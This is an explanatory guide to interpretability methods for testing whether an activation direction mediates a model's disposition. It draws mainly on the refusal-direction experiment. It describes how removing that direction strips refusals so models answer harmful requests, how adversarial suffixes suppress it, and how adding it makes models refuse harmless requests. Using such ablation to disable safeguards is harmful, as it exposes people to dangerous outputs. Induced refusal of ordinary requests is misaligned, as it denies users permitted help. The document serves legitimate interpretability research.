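# How to test the claim that an activation direction mediates a behavioral disposition

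## Background: directions, dispositions and the refusal experiment

A large language model is a program that continues text. It converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a series of layers, and uses the final list to predict the next word. Developers of chat assistants train such a model further so that it answers ordinary questions and declines dangerous ones. This training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, but nobody writes a rule for refusing into them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal numbers to find out how it produces its behavior.

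Researchers often report that one direction in a model's activation space mediates a broad behavioral tendency, meaning that the prompt's effect on the behavior passes wholly or partly through that direction. The best-known report comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Using a procedure that researchers still follow, they found a direction in each of 13 chat models that affected refusal. Deleting the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

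### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this list as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

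Nearly all current chat assistants are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately. Each part computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to that activation. The running total at any layer, called the residual stream, is the token's starting numbers plus everything that earlier parts have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

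Each layer adds to the residual stream, and what it adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can therefore insert information at a single layer and expect later layers to receive it. Deleting information at a single layer may not remove it for good, because a later layer may write it again.

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The activation's component along a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation extends that way. A direction need not line up with any one entry of the activation. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream space, together with the parameters that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual entries therefore have no special role, and researchers look for directions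 at any angle.

The search for a direction that corresponds to a concept or a habit assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as linearly represented if it has its own direction, the component along that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction shifts the model's behavior to match. A strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and a weak version only some. The survey finds real support for the weak version, and substantial evidence that some representations are not linear. Researchers therefore have to establish case by case whether a given tendency has a direction.

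### Dispositions and single responses

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, and they distinguish it from its manifestation, the breaking, and from the stimulus that causes the manifestation, such as a blow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behavior seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Its dispositions depend on how it would behave in the right conditions.

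A language model's disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of prompts. A single refusal is weak evidence of such a tendency. Chat models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, and rewording the request can also change the result. A model has a disposition to refuse harmful requests if it declines most of them over a wide range of topics and phrasings while answering harmless ones.

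Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, measured dispositions using 2,262 scenarios in which a user wants advice on choosing between two actions, one of which expresses a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. They drew 20 responses to each scenario from each of 25 models and recorded how often the model recommended the action that expressed the trait. A model's responses to the same scenario hardly varied, agreeing more than 90% of the time on average even where human annotators were evenly split. Repeating a question therefore adds little, and the evidence for a general tendency has to come from many different questions. Asking a model to describe itself is no substitute, because the models often described themselves as cautious and then recommended the impulsive action.

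Regular behavior can also result from how a model is questioned. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tested dozens of models with personality questionnaires and choice tasks, and traced much of their apparent personality to response bias, a tendency to answer according to a question's format regardless of its content. The prompt's framing can also outweigh the model's own tendencies. In *EigenBench* (2025), a comparison of five models under five assigned personas, the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. The paper interprets the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. However, the persona's larger share means that results obtained under one persona or set of instructions may not carry over to another.

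An intervention on a model can go wrong in two ways that resemble philosophers' counterexamples to simple definitions of a disposition. It may stop the refusals but leave most of the machinery for refusing in place. Similarly, a fragile glass in thick packing does not break when struck, yet many philosophers would say that it is still fragile and that the packing masks its fragility. An intervention may also produce refusals by a route that the model never normally uses. In the corresponding example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but striking it would prompt an irritable neighbor to tear it apart, so the neighbor mimics fragility.

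### Three operations

The experiments need only a little arithmetic, which can be illustrated with a model whose activations have two numbers. The model receives four requests, one harmful and one harmless about chemistry, and one of each about email.

| Request | Activation | Component along r | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmless, chemistry | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
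| Harmful, email | (3, 7) | 7.4 | (−1.44, 1.08) |
| Harmless, email | (0, 3) | 2.4 | (−1.44, 1.08) |

The first operation finds the direction. The experimenter averages the activations on the harmful requests, averages those on the harmless ones, and subtracts:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless) = (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4)

This is the difference in means. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8). The component of an activation x along r is the dot product r·x, which multiplies matching entries and sums the results. For the harmful chemistry request, this component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

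Removal, also called directional ablation, deletes that component:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

For the same request, x′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of zero along r. In the table, removal makes the harmful and harmless versions of each request identical, while chemistry and email remain as far apart as before. The numbers in the example were chosen to produce this ideal outcome. In a real model, the two kinds of request differ in many ways at once, and the removed component may also carry other information. Setting the component to zero also moves both kinds of request away from their normal values, including the harmless ones, whose average component was 2.2.

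Addition, or steering, moves an activation along the direction by a chosen amount a:

x′ = x + a r

With a = 5, the harmless chemistry request moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where its harmful counterpart began. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, which the experimenter has to choose, whereas removal subtracts whatever component each activation already has along the direction, so a second removal changes nothing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of how multiple-choice formats affect refusal, uses both formulas to check that its refusal direction behaves as expected.

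### How Arditi and colleagues ran the experiment

The project began as a search for a refusal circuit, a set of individual neurons and attention heads that together produce refusals. The team found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of the paper that they posted in April 2024. They then turned to directions, hypothesizing that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should induce refusal.

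The preview credits earlier teams with both the difference in means and steering, and with some partial results on refusal. In 2023, Zou and colleagues added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The same year, Rimsky and colleagues steered a model's multiple-choice answers toward and away from refusal, but their method did not get past refusals in free-form text. The new result was that removal worked on free-form answers in multiple models.

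The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate directions, and another 32 of each to choose among those directions. The harmful instructions came from existing safety-testing collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

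The method yields many directions, so the team had to choose one. A chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, and by then the model has processed the whole request. The team computed a difference in means at each of these positions in each layer, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on the validation prompts and, among those that passed some further checks, kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most. Adding the vector had to make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They also excluded the last layers, because a direction found there might only block the opening words of a typical refusal, and the team wanted something earlier and more general than a choice of words.

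Each direction was selected because it produced, on the validation prompts, the effects that the experiment was meant to demonstrate, so only results on fresh prompts count as evidence. The experiment also shows that each model has at least one effective direction, but it was not designed to show that there is only one.

The team removed the direction at every layer and token position, so that the model could not represent it. When they added the direction instead, they did so at every token position but only at the layer it came from. They added the raw difference in means, which corresponds to a = 5 in the example above. In the preview, they had used a slightly different method, setting the component on harmless prompts to its average value on harmful ones.

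### What removal and addition did

To test removal, the team used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten categories of harm, including fraud, malware and privacy violations. They gave each answer a refusal score and a safety score. For the refusal score, they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score came from Llama Guard 2, a separate model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

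The two scores can disagree, because an answer that is gibberish or off the subject counts as not refusing on the first and as safe on the second. Removing the direction from Llama-3 8B lowered its refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The direction clearly has a very large effect on this model. But the classifier still rated 15 answers in 100 as safe, and only one contained a stock refusal, so at least 14 were rated safe without refusing in the usual words. Judged by the phrase count alone, those 14 would have looked like compliance.

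To test adding the direction, the team gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse them. The preview gives examples from Gemma 7B. When asked for a list of five machine learning books, the steered model replied that providing one would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that games can be addictive and have no place in teaching.

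Arditi and colleagues concluded from these two results that the direction is both "necessary and sufficient" for refusal. They meant that refusal falls when they remove the direction and appears when they add it. The experiment did not test the much stronger logical sense of the phrase, in which the model never refuses without the direction and always refuses with it.

They also looked at a case in which refusal fails without any intervention on the activations. Certain strings of odd-looking text, known as adversarial suffixes, make a model comply with a harmful request when a user appends them to it. In one small model, the team found that one such suffix suppressed the refusal direction. This usefully adds to the main experiment because the component along that direction and the refusal behavior both decreased when only the prompt changed. However, a result from one suffix in one model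 is weak evidence for a general claim.

### Side effects and the system prompt

The loss of refusals would mean little if removing the direction had damaged the models generally, so Arditi and colleagues ran the altered models on the standard tests MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Most scores hardly changed. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU.

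Scores on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that invite a popular falsehood, fell by contrast in all 13 models. Such a consistent drop is unlikely to be noise, even allowing for the similarity of models from the same family. The team's explanation is that many of the questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models decline to discuss. That is plausible, but the results would also fit if the direction carried some broader caution about what to assert, in which case "refusal direction" would be too narrow a name.

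The system prompt made a larger difference. This is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation to give the model its standing instructions. Here the team used 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and counted how many the models answered harmfully after removal. (They made the removal permanent by changing the model's parameters, which is mathematically equivalent to deleting the component on every run.)

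| Model, after removal | Harmful answers with default system prompt | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

For Llama-2 7B, the figures are about 36 of 159 requests with the system prompt and 127 without it. Qwen 7B's figure changed only slightly, in the opposite direction. Llama-2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

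The Llama-2 result is the hardest in the study to reconcile with a simple reading of the title. With the direction removed, a one-paragraph system prompt was enough to prevent most of the harmful answers. Perhaps the model can refuse by some other route when the instructions are explicit. Or perhaps it no longer refused and followed the system prompt as it would any other instruction, by giving a bland, harmless reply. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations, because a bland reply lowers the share of harmful answers just as a refusal does. In either case, the measured effect of removing the direction depended heavily on the system prompt, which had nothing to do with the user's request.

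### What the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what their direction represents. They call it the "refusal direction" because of what happens when they intervene on it. In the preview, they allow that it may represent "harm", "danger", or something that matches no human concept.

The doubt arises from the first step of the method, because the two sets of prompts differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model refuses, so the difference in means mixes the two. The preview reports that harmful and harmless activations separate cleanly along a single axis, and treats this as strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension. But a model that recognized harm and never refused anything could show the same separation. In practice, models can recognize harm without refusing. The harmfulness directions that Zou and colleagues found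 still classified requests correctly after an adversarial suffix had cut the refusal rate. Arditi and colleagues' direction weakened under such a suffix, which suggests that it is more closely tied to refusal than to recognizing harm. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. This ties the direction more closely to the behavior, although the refused prompts will usually be more harmful too.

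Gemma's output calling the reading list harmful does not show whether the direction represents harm or triggers refusal directly, either. Steering a model along a harm direction might well make it call a list of books harmful, but triggering refusal directly might do the same, since the refusals the model learned in training usually came with reasons of that kind.

The team called their account "far from a complete understanding" of refusal. They did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request or how later layers turn it into a refusal, and they were unsure whether the finding would hold for larger models or other training methods. One of the project's supervisors later wrote that he had not thought the paper was a big deal at the time, because it was close to the standard view that most concepts are single directions. It has since been cited more than 400 times.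 Later work has qualified the result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal is not necessarily the only representation of it or a complete one.

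## State the claim so that it can fail

Let r be a direction and D a disposition, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The statement that r mediates D can mean any of seven things, which run roughly from weak to strong. An experiment that supports one of them may leave the rest untested.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The component along r differs between prompts that call up the behavior and prompts that don't, so an observer can read the behavior off it. | On new prompts, the component predicts the behavior no better than chance. |
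| Adding r produces the behavior (sufficiency). | No dose that leaves the text coherent makes the behavior more common, or a random direction of equal length works as well. |
| Removing r reduces the behavior (necessity). | The behavior continues at about the same rate, or removing a random direction reduces it as much. |
| Removing r reduces the behavior across the whole range of D (completeness). | The behavior survives on some topic, in some language or under some phrasing that normally calls it up. |
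| Intervening on r does little else (specificity). | Other behavior or abilities change as well. |
| r is the only route from the prompt to the behavior. | With the component along r fixed, switching from a harmless to a harmful prompt still changes the behavior. |
| r still carries D after further training. | The retrained model still shows the behavior, but removing r no longer reduces it. |

Arditi and colleagues tested addition and removal and checked some of the side effects. The other claims need their own experiments, because evidence for a weak claim is often no evidence for a stronger one.

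Researchers usually read a behavior off activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the prompt or response from the model's internal numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a probe can succeed even if the information plays no causal role, because the model may compute it without using it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) gives an example involving sycophancy, defined here as dropping a correct answer when the user challenges it. Steering with probe-derived vectors worked best in the attention heads and sometimes did worse than the baseline in the multilayer perceptrons.

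Producing a behavior by adding a direction to the activations does not show that the model normally produces it that way. Geiger and colleagues note that steering can push activations outside the range that any prompt would cause. In the extreme case, the component along a direction has the same value on every prompt. Adding more of it might make the model refuse everything, but the component could not explain why the model refuses some requests and answers others. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), exactly why steering works is still unclear, even though it controls refusal and many other behaviors.

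The range of prompts matters because a direction can stand for something narrower than its name suggests. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model refused a request because it represented the request as toxic or because the request mentioned a particular demographic group. Removing a direction for demographic groups could stop many refusals in a test set full of insults but none in a test set about explosives.

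### Total, direct and indirect effects

To claim that r is the only route, or one route among several, a researcher needs to measure how much of an effect passes through it. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for doing this. Pearl (2013) explains it in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, using the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, the mediator. To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken while on it. To isolate the direct effect, he imagines giving the drug and keeping each patient's aspirin at what that patient would have taken without the drug.

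In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the drug. Let x = 1 stand for a harmful request and x = 0 for a harmless request that otherwise matches it. M(x) is the component along r that request x produces. Y(x, m) is 1 if the model refuses request x when an experimenter sets the component to m, and 0 if it does not refuse. Without an intervention the component takes its natural value, so Y(x) = Y(x, M(x)). With E for the average over many pairs of requests, the definitions are:

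Total effect: TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, for a total effect of 0.90. Replacing each harmless request's component along r with that of its harmful partner raises refusals from 5% to 65%, so the natural indirect effect is 0.60. Replacing each harmful request's component with that of its harmless partner lowers refusals from 95% to 35%, so the natural direct effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Two thirds of the total effect therefore passes through r, and the remaining third through other paths.

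The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but Pearl's definitions guarantee that only for linear systems. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) instead defines the indirect effect with the treatment held at 1, as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. For this model it would be the drop from 95% to 35% on the harmful requests, again 0.60. With this definition, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, because E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels. In a system with a threshold, the two definitions can give opposite answers, so a report should state which one it uses.

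In medicine, the mixed term Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but has the aspirin intake they would have had without it. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) notes that no real-world experiment can observe this combination. With a language model, the experimenter can create it by running the model on the harmless request, saving the component's value, and then running the model on the harmful request with the saved value in place.

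In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through a single neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and gave that neuron the value it would have had with "man". In a related test on attention heads, intervening on only 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is so nonlinear. These results may not hold for other models and behaviors.

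### Removal, replacement and addition

Experiments on directions rarely measure a natural indirect effect, because they rarely set the component to a value from a matching prompt. In the background example, for instance, the harmful chemistry request had a component of 7.0 along r, and its harmless counterpart had 2.0.

| Intervention | Change in the component | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Give the harmless request the harmful value | 2.0 → 7.0 | Y(0, M(1)), for the natural indirect effect |
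| Give the harmful request the harmless value | 7.0 → 2.0 | Y(1, M(0)), for the natural direct effect |
| Remove r from the harmful request | 7.0 → 0 | Y(1, 0) |
| Add a to the harmless request | 2.0 → 2.0 + a | Y(0, M(0) + a) |

Removing the component sets it to zero, a value that neither request produces. Mueller and colleagues object that zero has no inherent meaning in an activation, whose default value may be different, and they prefer replacing it with an average over many prompts if the aim is to delete information. In Pearl's terms, fixing the mediator at a chosen value measures a controlled effect, whereas a natural effect uses the value the mediator would have taken on its own. Even if refusals stop when the component is set to zero, they might have continued at 2.0.

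Addition matches the indirect effect only at the right dose. In the example that dose is 5.0, and a dose of 15 would raise the harmless request's value to 17, far above any value in the table. In a real model the gap between harmful and harmless requests varies from pair to pair, so a constant dose will overshoot on some and fall short on others. Arditi and colleagues' preview came closer to an indirect effect than the final paper did, because it set the component to its average harmful value.

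The choice of intervention can change which parts of a model appear to matter. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, showed this for attention heads, using 50 pairs of requests such as instructions for planting a bomb and for planting a flower. They gave one head at a time the output it would have had on the other request. They then calculated

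score = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

where the original response is what the model normally writes for the flower request and the contrasting response is what it writes for the bomb request. Scoring whole responses lets them study behavior that no single word reveals. (The formula leaves out the baseline without an intervention, but that is the same for every head and does not affect the ranking.) They also ranked the heads in a second way, by setting each head's output to zero, and compared how well the top heads from each ranking worked for steering.

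Steering Qwen-14B toward refusal with a difference in means succeeded 46% of the time on average when applied to heads chosen by replacement, 27% for heads chosen by zeroing, and 25% for heads chosen at random. Zeroing was barely better than chance at finding heads that could induce refusal. But zeroing did better than replacement at switching the same model from prose to verse (36% against 28%), and in OLMo-13B, heads chosen by a probe did slightly better on refusal than those chosen by replacement (58% against 55%).

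Replacement needs carefully matched prompts, and Mueller and colleagues warn that it detects only what differs between them. If the prompts differ in both harmfulness and refusal, replacement cannot separate the two, and neither can the difference in means. Replacement also combines values from real prompts in a way that no single real prompt would have produced.

### Choosing the mediator

Before measuring an effect, a researcher has to decide what counts as the mediator. Mueller and colleagues compare the usual candidates, including whole layers, single neurons, attention heads and directions. All the information has to pass through a whole layer, so replacing all its activations with those from another prompt makes the model produce exactly the output it would have produced for that prompt. A whole layer therefore fully mediates every behavior, and showing that it mediates refusal doesn't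 explain refusal. The claim about refusal is interesting because it is about one dimension among thousands.

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues judge a mediator by four criteria: sparsity (it uses as little of the model as possible), generality (it explains the widest range of data), selectivity (it explains little besides the behavior in question) and faithfulness (the explanation stays true to the original model). Generality and selectivity correspond to completeness and specificity in the table of claims. A single direction is very sparse, but they expect it may lose some generality because it is so fine-grained.

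The description of the mediator should include the layers and token positions, as Mueller (2024) urges in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. In the refusal experiment, for example, Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer but added it at only one. Strictly, they showed that refusal depends on the components at all layers taken together, and that raising the component at one layer is enough to cause it. These two results concern different mediators, although both use the same direction.

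Geiger and colleagues define exactly what it means for a mediator to be the only route from prompt to behavior. Their theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which a simple causal diagram faithfully summarizes a complicated network. In the simplest diagram, one arrow runs from the prompt to the mediator and another from the mediator to the behavior, and no arrow bypasses the mediator. They prove that this diagram is correct when the indirect effect equals the total effect, which they call complete mediation. The equality must hold for every pair of prompts and in both orders, harmless to harmful and harmful to harmless.

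Removal alone can't establish such a diagram. Geiger and colleagues observe that deleting information tests whether a model uses a concept, but not how. To learn whether larger values of the component make refusal more likely, a researcher has to set it to several values and record how often the model refuses at each.

### A behavior with a threshold

A toy model shows how the usual tests can mislead. It has two internal signals, a and c, and it refuses a request whenever a + c exceeds 1. Harmless requests set both signals to 0. Harmful requests set both to 0.8 in one version of the model and to 1.2 in another.

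| Experiment on signal a | Harmful value 0.8 | Harmful value 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no intervention | a + c = 1.6, refuses | a + c = 2.4, refuses |
| Harmful request, a removed | a + c = 0.8, complies | a + c = 1.2, refuses |
| Harmless request, a given its harmful value | a + c = 0.8, complies | a + c = 1.2, refuses |
| Harmless request, 1.5 added to a | a + c = 1.5, refuses | a + c = 1.5, refuses |

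In the version with 0.8, removing a stops the refusal and adding 1.5 to a starts one, so a is both necessary and sufficient by the usual standard. But the model treats the two signals alike, so c passes the same two tests. Two research teams could each find a different signal and report it as the direction that mediates refusal, and both would have sound data. Passing both tests therefore doesn't show that a is the only route to refusal. At its natural value of 0.8, a cannot cause a refusal without c, and the second test fails to detect this only because it adds the larger value of 1.5.

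In the version with 1.2, removing a or c alone changes nothing, because the other signal is enough by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without either one of the rocks, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a related pattern called preemption, one cause produces the effect and keeps the other from acting, but the second takes over if the first is removed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that both patterns defeat the test of whether the outcome would have happened but for the cause. It describes how to avoid the problem by keeping part of the context fixed during the test. In the toy model, fixing c at 0 means that removing a now stops the refusal.

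The two definitions of the indirect effect disagree completely in this model. The total effect is 1 in both versions.

| Effect through a | Harmful value 0.8 | Harmful value 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect effect, Pearl's definition | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect effect, textbook's definition | 1 | 0 |

By the textbook's definition, a and c each carry the entire effect in the version with 0.8. By Pearl's definition, each carries the entire effect in the version with 1.2. A researcher who looks at only one of these numbers could therefore declare complete mediation in either version. If a were the only route, setting a to its harmful-request value on a harmless request would cause a refusal, and setting it to its harmless-request value on a harmful request would prevent one. Doing both of these checks prevents the mistake, because a fails the first check in one version and the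 second in the other.

Mueller recommends using both removal and injection to search for causes, and keeping any component that passes either test. That rule would find a and c in both versions. It works well for listing candidates, but a candidate claimed to be the only route must pass both tests at natural doses. The rule can also miss causes. With three signals of 0.6 each and the same threshold, removing one leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses, and injecting one alone gives only 0.6, so the model does not refuse. Each signal is then neither individually necessary nor individually sufficient. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) identifies such factors as a key challenge. An experimenter would have to intervene on two signals at once to see any change.

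We don't yet know how often real language models resemble the version with 1.2. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, though there were examples of preemption. He expected that causes would more often add up, so that each makes some measurable difference. In that case, a graded measurement can detect an effect that a count of refusals misses. Removing a in the version with 1.2 halves the total from 2.4 to 1.2, and the measured probability of refusing might fall even though the model still refuses every time.

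In a third version of the model, a signal g equals 1 on every prompt, and without it the model writes gibberish. Removing g eliminates refusals, so g passes the removal test, but removing it also eliminates every other coherent answer. The signal fails the replacement test because its value is the same on harmful and harmless requests, so swapping one value for the other changes nothing. The order of the seven claims is only rough because, as in this example, refusal can depend on g even though you can't tell from g whether the model is about to refuse.

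### What "necessary" and "sufficient" can mean

An experiment on a direction covers only a limited set of prompts and interventions, so it cannot establish necessity or sufficiency in the strict logical sense. The terms are still useful if the claim specifies four things.

- **The prompts.** If some harmful requests produce signals of 0.8 and others produce 1.2, a is necessary for refusing the first group and unnecessary for refusing the second.
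- **The intervention.** Signal g is necessary if the test is removal, and irrelevant if the test is replacement with the value from a harmless request.
- **The dose.** Raising a by 1.5 is sufficient for refusal, while raising it by 0.8 is not.
- **The model.** Suppose further training raises c from 0.8 to 1.2 on harmful requests and leaves a alone. Signal a is no longer necessary, although nothing about a itself has changed.

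A claim with these details can fail. For example, a researcher could predict that removing r at every layer of Llama-3 8B will bring stock refusals below 5% on 100 new harmful requests, and that removing a random direction will leave them above 90%. Anyone with access to the model can check that prediction, and a single run could prove it wrong. "Refusal is mediated by r" is hard to refute, because its defender can always reply that an unfavorable result used the wrong prompts or too weak an intervention.

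## Remove the direction and measure what stops

A removal test compares how often a model shows a behavior with a direction in place and with it deleted. Before running one, an experimenter has to decide how to compute the direction, which layers to delete it from, what value to leave in its place, and what to compare the result with. A poor choice on any of these can hide a real effect or produce a false one.

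### A removal test from start to finish

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, made most of these choices well in a test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behavior tested was the model's tendency to ask a clarifying question instead of answering a mildly objectionable request, such as one to draft a message with an unkind premise. A panel of AI models labeled the responses and found this behavior on 42 of 100 such requests.

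Jalal-Kamali split the requests into halves, computed a difference-in-means direction from one half, and tested removing it on the other. The halves then swapped roles so that every request was used once for testing. The activations used to compute the direction came from the last token of the prompt at layer 40 of 80. The test removed the component along the direction at all 80 layers, and a third run removed a random direction instead.

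| Clarifying questions | First split | Second split | Both splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 44 of 100 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 42 of 100 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 14 of 100 |

Removal eliminates 57% of the behavior in the first split, 78% in the second, and 68% in the two combined, calculated as 1 − after/before.

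How precise is the 68%? Every request went through both conditions, so the calculation can use the individual requests that changed. Removal stopped the behavior on b = 32 requests (14 in the first split and 18 in the second) and started it on c = 2, both in the first split. With n = 100 requests, the drop and its standard error are:

drop = (b − c)/n = 0.30

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 9)/100 = 0.05

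The 95% interval is therefore about 20 to 40 percentage points. For the fraction eliminated, a similar calculation on the logarithm of after/before gives a standard error of √(34/(44 × 14)) = 0.235 and an interval of about 50% to 80%. The direction clearly accounts for a large part of the habit, but these data can't distinguish half from four fifths.

Jalal-Kamali used McNemar's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if each changed request were equally likely to go either way. That probability is 0.4% for a split of 14 to 2 and about 1 in 130,000 for 18 to 0.

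The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable for rates close to zero. Arditi and colleagues used it for their error bars, and it comes to 1 percentage point for Llama-3 8B, where removing the direction left 1 stock refusal in 100. A 95% interval built from that figure would extend below zero. The Wilson interval, which Jalal-Kamali used for rates in the same study, stays between 0 and 1. For 1 in 100 it runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so even this very strong result doesn't rule out a true rate of 5%.

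The two halves also produced similar directions. The cosine between two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The fitted directions had a cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the two random directions. A direction from a regularized linear classifier separated the test requests about as well, but the classifier directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29. Many different directions can separate the same small set of examples, so an experimenter can't infer from good separation which one the model uses.

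### Directions that detect and steer but fail on removal

In a 2026 online report, an independent researcher compared three tests of a direction: whether it detects a behavior, whether adding or subtracting it steers the behavior, and whether removing it reduces the behavior. The researcher computed directions both as a difference in means and with logistic regression, a standard classifier. Every direction could steer behavior. Detection was generally strong, with scores of at least 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the removal results were much less consistent.

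| Model and behavior | Difference in means removed | Logistic-regression direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusal rises by 3 points | Refusal falls |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Sycophancy falls | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails (detection score only 0.49) | Fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Neither the difference in means nor logistic regression was a reliable way to compute a direction. On sycophancy, only the difference in means worked, and in Gemma-2, only logistic regression did.

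The researcher attributes the failures of the difference in means to a confound. Harmful prompts may also be longer or more formal than the harmless ones, in which case the difference in means points partly toward length or formality. To correct for this, the researcher found the direction along which prompts of the same class vary most, deleted it from the activations, and computed the difference in means again, a procedure the report calls whitening. In Gemma-2, removing the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. Removing the original direction had raised them by 3 points, which could easily be noise, but the change from +3 to −17 suggests that the original direction missed most of what the model was using to refuse.

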